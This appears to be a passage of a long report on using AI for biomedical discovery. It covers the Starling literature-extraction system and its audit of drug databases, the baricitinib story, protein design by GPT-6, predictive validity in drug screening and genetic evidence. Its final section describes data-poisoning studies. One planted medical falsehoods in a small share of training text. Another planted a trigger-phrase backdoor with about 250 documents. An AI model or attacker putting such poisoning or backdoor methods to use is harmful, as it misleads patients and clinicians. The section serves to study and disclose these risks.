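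OpenAI estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for professional or graduate-level life science, and about three quarters of them use it to find, combine and compare papers. This is good evidence that scientists want help reading papers.

### Turning papers into a dataset

Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Self Driving Datasets*, put the argument to a harder test. Their team, at the University of Pennsylvania and funded partly by the US defence research agency DARPA, built a system called Starling that reads papers and writes out their findings as a table. A user types a request in ordinary English, such as finding every molecule whose ability to cross the blood-brain barrier appears in the literature. (The barrier is the lining of blood vessels that keeps many substances out of the brain.) The process then goes like this:

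1. The team has already converted 22.5 million articles from PubMed into text and tables, leaving out the figures.
2. A language model has tagged every mention of 19 kinds of thing in those articles, including molecules, genes, proteins and diseases. It ties each one to a standard name, so that "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" count as the same drug. The tags exist because running a model over every article for each new request would cost too much.
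3. One AI agent writes search filters, for example that a passage must mention both a small molecule and the blood-brain barrier. A second agent samples the matches to estimate how many are relevant, and also samples promising passages that the filters shut out. A third suggests repairs. They aim for 80% of matches to be relevant and for no more than 15% of the promising excluded passages to be.
4. The system extracts findings from a few papers without a fixed format, compares them and settles on a set of columns. For oral bioavailability, the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream, one column records whether the patient had eaten.
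5. A model reads through the matching passages and fills in a row for each finding, along with the passage that supports it.
6. A smaller model, trained on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, throws out any row that fails one of five checks. These include whether the passage really contains the claim and whether the row names the right molecule.

Across six subjects this produced about 6.3 million rows, from 91,000 on lethal doses to 3 million on links between genes and diseases. Each row has some provenance, since a reader can trace it to the article and passage. Jones and colleagues gave five of the requests to five general AI research assistants, which mostly downloaded existing databases and reformatted them. Anthropic's Claude, working with a coding agent, returned 4,525 rows on oral bioavailability that cited four articles in total.

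Starling found 96% of the molecules in a standard collection on oral bioavailability, but only 44% in one on the blood-brain barrier and 32% in one on lethal doses. Either the curators used sources beyond the articles Starling read, or Starling missed molecules in those articles.

### Errors in curated databases

Jones and colleagues used the extracted rows to check four hand-curated databases commonly used to train and test models. For every molecule with at least three Starling rows, they compared the majority label in those rows with the database's label. Where the two differed, people read the supporting papers and decided which was right, checking 8,765 extracted rows in all.

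| Database | Subject | Molecules in dispute | Database wrong | Starling wrong | Database error rate | Starling error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioavailability_Ma | Oral bioavailability | 34 | 25 | 0 | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| BBB_Martins | Blood-brain barrier | 138 | 98 | 10 | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| LD50_Zhu | Lethal dose | 95 | 37 | 10 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| B3DB | Blood-brain barrier | 316 | 214 | 20 | 19.7% | 1.8% |

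The papers left most of the remaining disputes unresolved. The error rates are shares of all molecules with three or more rows, including those where Starling and the database agreed.

Some of the errors are obvious to anyone who knows the drugs. BBB_Martins lists levodopa, the standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, and thiopental, a general anaesthetic, as unable to enter the brain, but both must enter it to work. It lists loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, as entering the brain, although a transport protein pumps it back out.

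The audit does make Starling look somewhat better than it is. Nobody checked the molecules on which Starling and the database agreed, so any error they share went undetected. The reviewers worked from the passages that Starling had found. The comparison also sets a majority of at least three rows against a single label, so it provides little evidence about molecules that only one paper mentions.

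The majority answer also deserves some suspicion. Starling has 2,503 rows on levodopa and the blood-brain barrier, and 91% of them record that it crosses. Nobody has measured this thousands of times, so many of the rows must come from authors repeating a textbook fact in passing. This fact is true, but a false claim would become the majority in the same way if enough authors repeated it.

To estimate Starling's own error rate, the team had two leading models check at least 3,000 of its rows on each subject. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 marked 0.6% to 4.7% of rows as wrong, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.4 marked 5.1% to 7.8%. People who checked 50 rows on each of two subjects accepted 97.3% and 94.0%. Jones and colleagues compare the models' figures with the 16.5% error rate for BBB_Martins, but these are different kinds of error, and the comparison in the table is fairer. The models checked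 whether a row matches its passage, so a row that accurately copies a paper's mistake counts as correct.

### The missing conditions

A database that gives each molecule one label also leaves out the conditions of the experiment. A third of the molecules with more than five rows on the blood-brain barrier or lethal dose had at least two different outcomes, each in 20% or more of their rows. Some of this variation is error, but much of it is real. Loperamide can reach the brain if another drug blocks the pump that normally keeps it out, and a meal can change how much of a drug reaches the blood.

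Jones and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in a molecule's reported lethal doses each condition explains. They attribute 56% to the route by which the dose was given (by mouth, by injection and so on). This is probably too high, because the calculation includes molecules with as few as two rows. If one row is oral and the other an injection, the route automatically explains all of the variation, because each route has only one value. The effect is surely real, since toxicologists routinely find that the same dose does more harm by injection, but its size is uncertain.

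The team then tested whether the extra rows improve prediction. It trained MiniMol, a model that predicts a molecule's properties from its structure, on the curated databases with and without Starling's rows. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen molecule with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the curated tests, the score rose from 0.692 to 0.779 for oral bioavailability and fell from 0.916 to 0.909 for the blood-brain barrier. The fall means little because about a sixth of the audited labels in the blood-brain barrier database are wrong.

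The largest gains came where the curated data had been thin. Some molecules enter the brain only because a protein carries them in. On these, MiniMol scored 0.443 when trained on curated data, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.693 after the team added the literature. For molecules that diffuse into the brain, the score rose from 0.665 to 0.728. Scores for lethal dose followed the same pattern, rising from 0.557 to 0.706 for molecules that are far more toxic by injection than by mouth and hardly changing for those with a smaller gap.

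These last tests use rows that Starling extracted, so a model trained on other Starling rows may partly be learning quirks of the extraction. The bioavailability result avoids this problem because people labelled the test set independently. MiniMol also appears to have used only molecular structure as input in all the tests. If so, the improvement came from a larger and more varied set of molecules, and the recorded conditions helped by showing where the old data had failed. Jones and colleagues make a good case that a model given the conditions as inputs would do better still, but testing that is a separate experiment.

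### Baricitinib and BEN-2293

The best-known treatment to come out of reading the literature is baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In early 2020 BenevolentAI, a London drug-discovery company, searched its knowledge graph for drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. A knowledge graph is a network of linked facts, such as which drug blocks which protein, and software had extracted many of this graph's links from papers. Richardson and colleagues described the search in a letter to *The Lancet* that February.

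They reasoned that the virus probably enters lung cells through a process that the protein AAK1 helps control, so a drug that blocks AAK1 might keep the virus out. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Regulators had approved 47 of these for some medical use, and six of the 47 bound the protein strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib had milder side effects, and an ordinary daily dose produced enough of it in the blood to block AAK1, so the team proposed a trial.

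Three large trials in hospital patients followed. The US National Institutes of Health sponsored the first, ACTT-2. Eli Lilly, which sells baricitinib, ran COV-BARRIER, and the University of Oxford ran RECOVERY.

| Trial | Patients | What it compared | Main result | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir with or without baricitinib | Median recovery in 7 days, against 8 | 5.1%, against 7.8% |
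| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care plus baricitinib or a placebo | 27.8% got worse, against 30.5% | 8%, against 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | Deaths were the main result | 12%, against 14% |

The trial results are more mixed than most accounts suggest. ACTT-2 met its main goal, but its difference in deaths could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal, which was to stop patients from needing more help with breathing or dying, though deaths fell markedly. RECOVERY, by far the largest trial, found a 13% relative reduction in deaths. When its investigators pooled all nine completed trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, the reduction was 20%. The FDA allowed emergency use of baricitinib in November 2020, nine months after the letter, and fully approved it in May 2022.

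So the method quickly found a drug that saves lives, but the prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. Hoang and colleagues (2021) gave baricitinib to infected macaques and found that it calmed inflammation in the lungs without reducing the amount of virus. Doctors now use it against the body's overreaction to the infection, which is close to what it does in arthritis. Doctors tried tocilizumab, another arthritis drug, simply because it reduces inflammation, and it also reduced deaths in RECOVERY. Somebody might well have tried baricitinib for the same reason, though perhaps later.

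BenevolentAI's own drug, an eczema ointment called BEN-2293, did worse. The company used its platform to choose a family of proteins called Trk receptors as the target, on the theory that they drive both the itch and the inflammation, and then designed the drug to block them. In April 2023 it announced that the ointment had been safe in a Phase IIa trial (the early part of Phase II) but had not significantly improved itch or inflammation compared with a placebo. The result alone doesn't show whether the target was wrong or too little of the drug reached the right cells.

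One success and one failure are too few to give a success rate, but they do show where reading is likely to help most. With baricitinib, other people had already made the drug, tested its safety and measured which proteins it binds, so the graph only had to connect those facts. BEN-2293 depended on being right about an unproven cause of a disease, which is the problem Koller says more reading can't solve. Baricitinib doesn't count as a drug AI discovered, since it was already on sale. OpenAI acknowledges that by mid-2025 no drug discovered or designed by AI had made it through Phase III.

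### Proteins from a general-purpose model

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins with reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. If a model trained on a broad mix of material could do laboratory-grade molecular design, that would be evidence against the idea that each problem needs its own purpose-built dataset.

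In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, gives a success rate of 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

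GPT-6.2 drew the shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to make. The binders were unevenly spread across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 for the immune protein IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested equal numbers for each target, the success rate would be about 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA.

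The models did better in a second, less demanding experiment, in which they wrote new sequences for the parts of existing antibodies that bind their targets. Of 182 redesigned versions of six small antibodies, 70% bound, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies already in medical use.

OpenAI also reports computer tests on 14 kinds of task. In one, which requires building a protein around a fixed fragment, its best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised parts of some of these tests. The laboratory results deserve more weight. OpenAI made the same point about an earlier, specialised protein model in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes computer evaluations of protein models as "often of limited value" because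 gains may not carry over to the real world.

This result is impressive for a general-purpose model, but somewhat less impressive as evidence for the value of training on text. Laboratory work produced the structures of the targets and the data behind the programs that filtered the designs, and some of the same public data may well have been in GPT-6's training mix. Binding is also an early step. OpenAI lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as still to be tested, and none of these tests would show whether the target matters to a disease.

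### Hypotheses that reached the bench

Advocates of reading have in mind something closer to a language model proposing a new idea about a disease, which an experiment then supports. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported one such case in 2025 with a system called Robin. Its agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris. They proposed drugs that might do this, and scientists tested them on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results and suggested a second round of tests, in which ripasudil, a glaucoma medicine already used in Japan, increased the cells' clearing activity. The study did not test the drug in patients with the disease.

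Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them stopped cancer cells from growing in the laboratory. Both results are real but modest. Many drugs change how cells behave in a dish, and neither study compared its hits with what a good specialist would have proposed in the same time.

By August 2026 there were more cases, but the evidence was still scattered. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". She contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer almost for free, so a model can generate thousands and keep the good ones. A biological test is slow and expensive, and researchers often learn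 only part of what they want to know from it.

Other recent systems stop before the experiment. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a team of AI agents that combines genetic, cellular and clinical evidence. It analysed 55,984 clinical trials, proposed a treatment strategy for lung cancer and suggested why the drug vixarelimab had disappointed in a bowel disease trial. Its makers say these hypotheses still need testing. Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports objections to describing the system as the discoverer, on the grounds that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. These objections concern credit and don't address how often such systems are right.

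If ideas become easy to generate, testing them becomes the bottleneck, a report by MIT and Google concludes, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). A model that produces a hundred plausible treatments from the literature creates a need for a hundred experiments. Using models to read the literature can still save a great deal of time if it improves the order in which researchers run those experiments. Showing this would require counting the hypotheses that failed as well as those that worked, and the published cases are mostly successes.

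### What the papers leave out

The main objection to relying on papers is that they leave out a lot, especially disappointing results, as Hudson points out. Reading the full text instead of abstracts or databases partly addresses this.

Going back to the papers recovers the experimental conditions that researchers usually wrote down and curators dropped. It also recovers many negative results. A paper on twenty compounds may include a table showing that fifteen never reached the brain, even if the abstract mentions only the other five. Starling's table of chemical reactions has an entry for the outcome of every reaction. In CHORISO, a large existing collection, about 44% of reactions show a yield of zero, and a user can't tell which of them failed and which lack a figure. Starling also found about 401,000 reaction products that were in none of the five databases the team compared it with.

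Starling ignores figures, so it misses any value that appears only as a point on a graph. Engineers can probably close this gap. A model that reads images could recover some of these values, though a number read off a graph is less precise than the original.

A model that learns only from papers cannot recover unpublished studies, and journals never published the pivotal results of most of the failed drugs that Hwang and colleagues followed. Papers also usually omit the individual readings behind an average. A hospital or company could give a model access to its own files, but then the model would be learning from the measurements themselves.

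Full text doesn't correct errors in the papers themselves, either. Jones and colleagues say that Starling accepts papers' claims as stated and cannot weigh one source against another, so its gene data fall short of the standard of evidence required by ClinVar, a curated database of genetic variants. Some published findings fail when other laboratories repeat them, and someone could plant false ones. Readers can trace a claim to its source through the supporting passage attached to each row, but checking whether it is true requires another measurement.

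## The case that a measurement's link to patients matters most

Koller and Hudson want scientists to make new measurements, and OpenAI thinks models could get far more out of the published ones. Andreas Bender, who works on computational methods in drug discovery, argued in August 2026 that the source of the data matters less than whether they predict what happens to patients. His article, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. His co-authors include Shaywitz and Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst who now runs Etheros, a company developing drugs for neurodegeneration. Scannell has also sold advice to firms that market disease models, so he has a stake in the idea that such models vary in quality.

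The group ranks predictive validity above the quantity and reliability of data. Shaywitz explains that very reproducible data about a weak proxy (a stand-in for the outcome that matters) mostly let scientists describe the wrong thing more precisely.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) uses stroke research as one example of how this happens. By 2007, at least 883 candidate drugs had shown some benefit in animals with strokes. Doctors had tried 97 of them in people, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. Researchers gave the drug tirilazad a median of 10 minutes after the stroke in 19 published animal studies, but a median of five hours after it in the human trials, which failed. Most animal studies also measured the volume of damaged brain tissue, while trials measured whether patients regained function. Many of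 the animal studies were too small or weren't blinded, but correcting those flaws wouldn't have fixed the timing or the choice of outcome.

### Why results don't carry over

A biological measurement holds under the conditions in which it was made. A drug that kills one type of cell at one concentration may do nothing to another type, or may need a dose no patient could tolerate. Shaywitz adds that two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment, on the same cells at the same concentration, and get materially different results because of a detail that seemed incidental.

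Cancer drug screening shows how a weak link to patients can affect a whole field. The US National Cancer Institute began routinely testing compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells in 1955, and switched to 60 human cancer lines in 1985. Cell lines that thrive in a laboratory tend to grow fast, and the chemotherapy drugs of the time mostly killed dividing cells. The screens found drugs that cure some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but those drugs did little for most patients with advanced disease. Some blood cancers double in mass in one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more.

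Scannell and colleagues use a term from physics, "domain of validity", for the range of conditions in which a test predicts well. The cancer screens had a narrow domain, and companies relied on them far outside it. Tahoe-100M, the largest of the drug-perturbation datasets, may also have a narrow domain, because all 50 of its cell lines come from cancers.

Pooling datasets can mislead for the same reason. Combining results from a hundred laboratories gives a model more examples, but a column headed "potency" may mix results from different cells, doses and procedures. Unless somebody recorded those conditions, the model can't separate differences between compounds from differences between methods. This group therefore values provenance records mainly for showing which measurements are comparable and which patients they might apply to.

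Pooled data can also contain a pattern that has little to do with the question. The supplement to Bender's article describes a study that compiled bitter and non-bitter compounds and looked for the chemical features that best separated them. The top features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and many carry sugars, so the sugars mostly reflected where the compounds came from. A chemist would spot this quickly, but similar biases are common in chemical datasets and usually harder to see.

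### Binding molecules and drugs

Researchers have plenty of data on binding because it is quick to measure. Databases such as ChEMBL and PubChem list more than a million bioactive ligands, which are molecules that bind to a protein and have some biological effect. Only a few thousand drugs are on the market, so there are several hundred known ligands for every drug.

A ligand needs many other properties to become a drug. It has to reach the bloodstream and stay there long enough, avoid binding to most other proteins, build up in the diseased tissue, cause no unacceptable harm and make patients better.

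The ratio indicates where a model has examples to learn from. It isn't a failure rate, since chemists never tried to develop many of those ligands as medicines. A model trained on a million ligands will probably become very good at proposing ligands, as GPT-6 did with small proteins. Whether that leads to more drugs depends on the other requirements, for which data are much scarcer.

Bender and his co-authors would judge a model by whether it improves a real decision, such as which experiment to run or which weak programme to stop. They note that two models can have nearly identical overall scores even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting those with safety problems. A team screening thousands of candidates needs different strengths in a model than a team choosing one compound for a human trial.

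### What a better test is worth

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculate how much the quality of a test matters in drug research. They treat the research as a search through a large number of candidates, nearly all of which would fail. Each candidate has a true benefit to patients, which nobody knows yet, and a score on some test, such as a cell experiment, a mouse study, a scientist's hunch or an AI model's prediction. Predictive validity is the correlation, *r*, between score and benefit across all the candidates. The score is useless when *r* is 0 and ranks the candidates perfectly when *r* is 1.

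A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off between a better test and more testing. Suppose that scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations above the average candidate. The steps are then:

1. A candidate that scores *s* on the test has an expected benefit of *r* × *s*. If *r* is 0.5, a candidate three standard deviations above average on the test is, on average, only one and a half above average in patients.
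2. A company tests *N* candidates and picks the top scorer. Its expected score is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from the bell curve, which is about 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.
3. The expected benefit of the pick is therefore *r* times that maximum.

| Correlation with true benefit | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
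| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.77 | 1.93 | 2.97 | 3.74 |

With a correlation of 0.50, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.25 to 1.93. A company could get the same gain by testing only 100 candidates and raising the correlation to about 0.77. Testing a million candidates with a correlation of 0.20 gives a lower expected benefit than testing 100 with a correlation of 0.50.

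When few candidates are good enough to work in patients, the average benefit understates the effect of a better correlation between the measurement and results in patients. Scannell and Bosley therefore calculate the chance that the chosen candidate is good enough. In the 2022 paper's example, one candidate in a thousand is good enough and the company screens 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. To get the same result by screening more, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates.

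More testing helps if the test is good. In the table, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.27 at the lowest correlation and 1.04 at the highest. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview by Lubroth, Scannell said that it is best to have both quality and quantity, but that training AI on results from unrepresentative experiments only raises "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

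The calculation is idealised. Scannell and Bosley tried distributions other than the bell curve, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. The calculation also applies only where good candidates are rare, so it is a better guide to early research than to clinical trials.

The history of antibiotics seems to show that a test's link to patients can matter more than the number of compounds tested. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk found Prontosil, the first useful sulfa drug, by testing probably no more than several hundred dyes in infected mice. Decades later GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins, and none produced a broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test whose results have a correlation of 0.8 with results in patients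 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million on a test with a correlation of 0.2.

Nobody measured either of those correlations, so the match is only suggestive. GlaxoSmithKline also had a harder task, since it wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, and its compound collection was poorly suited to finding antibiotics. But tests in infected mice did reflect something that tests on isolated proteins can't. Bacteria keep many compounds out and pump others back out, so a compound may bind its protein well in a test tube and never reach it in a patient. The body has to convert the dye that led to Prontosil into its active form, so the dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish, and a modern protein screen would have missed it.

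However, a test can forecast well without being lifelike. For years scientists could barely grow the hepatitis C virus in cells, which held up drug research. In 1999 a team reported a shortened viral genome, called a replicon, that lacks the genes for the virus's structure but still copies itself in cultured cells. Drugs had to block this copying to work. Replicons helped researchers find most of the first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus, and these now cure the infection.

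Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, where a tenth of the candidates are good, one test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33 candidates screened for each good one, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. Adding a test that correlates closely with an earlier one but only weakly with results in patients can even make the choices worse. Developers often check an AI model by testing whether it predicts the result of a cell experiment. A high score is good evidence that the model could replace the experiment, but it is weak evidence about patients unless the experiment predicts what happens to them.

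Scannell and Bosley also use the model to explain why drug research became less efficient as its tools improved, a trend OpenAI blames on divided fields. Tests that forecast well soon lead to good drugs. Those drugs become cheap generics, and companies stop working on the disease, as happened with stomach acid. Tests for untreatable diseases stay in use because they haven't worked, so the average test in use gets worse. Scannell and Bosley offer this as a hypothesis, which would account for a long decline without any shortage of data. It is hard to check because nobody has a record of how accurate past tests' forecasts were.

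### Human genetics

Human genetic evidence is the best-documented predictor of a drug's clinical success. Some people are born with a variant that makes a gene's protein more or less active. If they get a disease unusually often or unusually rarely, the variant works like a rough, lifelong trial of a drug that acts on the same protein. People born with a weakened PCSK9 gene, for example, have low cholesterol and less heart disease, which led companies to develop drugs that block the gene's protein.

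Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated how much this kind of evidence helps. Several of them worked for the investment firm Deerfield Management or for drug-development companies, and Minikel works at the Broad Institute. They compared 29,476 pairs of target and disease from a commercial database of drug programmes with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Only 2,166 pairs (7.3%) qualified.

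Supported pairs went from Phase I to the market 2.6 times as often as the rest. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal disorders. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) of the drug-discovery company Gero repeated the analysis with their own software and got 2.63. In their analysis, supported pairs passed Phase I only 1.08 times as often as the rest, and their advantage was largest in Phase II, at 1.59 times. One would expect this pattern if genetics mainly helps to identify targets that matter to the disease.

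The same study shows how pooling data can mislead. With trial data from one curated public source, the ratio was 2.92, but combining several open sources lowered it to about 1.5. Much of the drop came from a broader and less precise list of the diseases each drug was for. Some of the drop is arithmetic, because the broader list raised the success rate of unsupported pairs from 14% to 36%, which left supported pairs less room to do better. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to this effect, fell only from 2.53 to 2.25. The genetic signal was still there, but the pooled ratio alone would have made it look much weaker.

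The 2.6 figure has important limits:

- It is a ratio. If an unsupported programme has an 8% chance of approval, a supported one has about 21%, so nearly four in five would still fail.
- It looks backwards. Researchers discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had started, and the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the gain from choosing targets this way in future remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, all at the drug company AbbVie, tested whether the evidence predicted later successes. It did for Mendelian links.
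- It ignores direction. A drug that blocks a protein counts as supported even if the genetics suggests that patients need more of that protein.
- It covers only programmes that had already reached trials, so it doesn't give the odds that a newly discovered gene will make a good target. In type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of marketed drugs. Of 645 genes that large population studies have added since 2020, two are.

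Genetic evidence is also limited, supporting only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs now in trials. Scannell and colleagues wrote in 2022 that genetics had not yet helped much with mood disorders, and Scannell is wary of what he calls "genetic triumphalism". Many psychiatric drugs bind to a lot of proteins at once, and scientists still argue about how lithium and the diabetes drug metformin work. A search limited to one genetically supported target would have missed these drugs.

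Koller's newsletter also cites the genetic results as confirmation that knowing the cause of a disease improves the odds. Shaywitz agrees that understanding a mechanism is a powerful way to improve forecasts, but thinks there are others. A reliable blood marker, or a pattern that an AI system finds in patients' data, might predict an outcome that nobody can yet explain. If he is right, a company with good evidence that such a forecast holds could sometimes do without the map of causes that Koller wants to build.

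### Judging a test before the trials are done

One obvious objection is that nobody knows a test's predictive validity until many drugs have gone through trials, by which time the information is much less useful. Scannell and colleagues largely concede this, and compare predictive validity to dark matter. Companies put only high-scoring candidates into trials, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even with a fair sample, it would take hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with confidence.

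They answer that a rough estimate is much better than none, and that companies seldom make one. In a review of 28 briefing documents for drugs entering Phase I, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

Where many drugs have gone through trials, researchers can check whether a new test separates the known successes from the failures. An industry-led consortium has drawn up such standards for laboratory models of the human liver, such as organoids and organ chips. A good model should make set amounts of urea and albumin, and should react to drugs known to damage the liver but not to safer drugs of the same class. The standards give little guidance on doses, or on how closely the results must match what doctors see. This kind of calibration is also hardest where it would be most useful, in diseases such as Alzheimer's, because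 it needs drugs that work and these diseases have very few.

For those diseases, they recommend a scorecard. One existing version compares an animal model with the human disease in eight respects, including genetics, symptoms and response to known drugs. For Alzheimer's, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the criteria and then a week or two to assess each type of mouse or rat. That work would cost little compared with the roughly $100 million it takes to bring one candidate to Phase I. But the scores are expert judgements, and there is little proof yet that they predict anything. To turn even three scores into a formula, researchers would need about 70 tests whose true performance they already knew.

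They also suggest learning from past programmes. Some ways of treating a disease, such as proton pump inhibitors for duodenal ulcers, have succeeded every time and others have failed every time, so researchers could compare the early tests behind them. The evidence for genetics came from this kind of study. Progress may be slow, though. Shaywitz, who worked on early markers of drug effects at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls how much validation a team wanted before it would stop a programme because of a marker. Regulators ask for even more validation, and a company that pays for the work also helps its rivals.

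One of the 2022 paper's examples has since turned out badly. A programme funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health looked for a good early test of drugs for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure common in depression, before it chose a drug. It settled on a brain scan that records how strongly a reward centre responds when a person expects to win money. In a trial of about 90 people, aticaprant (then known as JNJ-67953964) normalised the scans, and Janssen went on to test it in patients with major depression. Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company, stopped the Phase III programme in March 2025 because the drug wasn't effective enough.

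## What goes wrong with medical data taken from the web

Bender and Scannell judge a measurement by how well it predicts what happens to patients, which assumes that somebody took the measurement. That assumption may not hold for data from the web, because anyone can post an article or a spreadsheet, and a developer who copies it often can't tell whether the patients in it exist. Researchers have traced several cases in which false or untraceable medical material passed from the web into AI models, and sometimes from there into journals and perhaps clinics.

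### False text in a training corpus

Data poisoning means planting false material in a training set so that a model learns it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources that many developers have used to train language models. The team, led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health in New York, wanted to know how little false text would make a model's medical answers worse.

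Alber and colleagues began by measuring how exposed The Pile is. Their supplement sorts the dataset's 22 sources by whether anyone checks what goes in. They count 15 as stable, including PubMed's abstracts and articles, patents and Wikipedia. The other seven, among them Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles, accept nearly anything. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile, but 27.4% come from unmoderated sources, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. That share depends on which sources count as moderated. Alber's team counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but granted that vandalism of little-read articles may escape notice.

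The researchers then trained their own models from scratch, some on clean text and some on text in which medical falsehoods replaced a small fraction of the original. In the first six poisoned models, 0.5% or 1% of the training text was false. Later experiments lowered the share to 0.001%, or one token in every 100,000. The models were small by current standards, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained on about 31 billion and 105 billion tokens respectively. At the lowest setting, the false text came to between 300,000 and a million tokens, the length of a few long novels.

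To test the models, the researchers gave each one the start of a phrase, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. People then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. Artsi and colleagues report that harmful passages rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training text was replaced. This is a small effect, about five more harmful passages in every hundred even if the figure means percentage points.

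The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on general language tests and on five sets of medical questions, including some from professional licensing exams. This is arguably the more worrying result, because developers rely on such tests when they decide whether a medical model is fit for use. An exam covers hundreds of topics, so a model can be badly wrong about one vaccine and still get nearly the same score. The models' size may also explain the result, because a model this small probably scores only a little above guessing on medical exams, which leaves little room for its score to fall.

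NYU Langone makes the study sound broader than it was by saying that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The team poisoned only models that it had trained itself. Artsi and colleagues write that the harmful answers came from adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the study's supplement lists ordinary phrases. The team's models also hadn't been through the further training that companies use to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, which might or might not reduce the effect.

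The closest later evidence on larger models comes from a non-medical experiment. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported planting documents in training data that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If false medical claims behave the same way, the share of false text needed to do damage shrinks as models grow and could fall below 0.001%.

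False medical claims may not affect models in the same way as a planted trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. Accurate writing about vaccines contradicts a false claim about them, and a larger corpus contains more of that writing. Nobody has repeated the medical experiment at the scale of current models, so the size of the risk to them is a guess.

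### Checking answers against known facts

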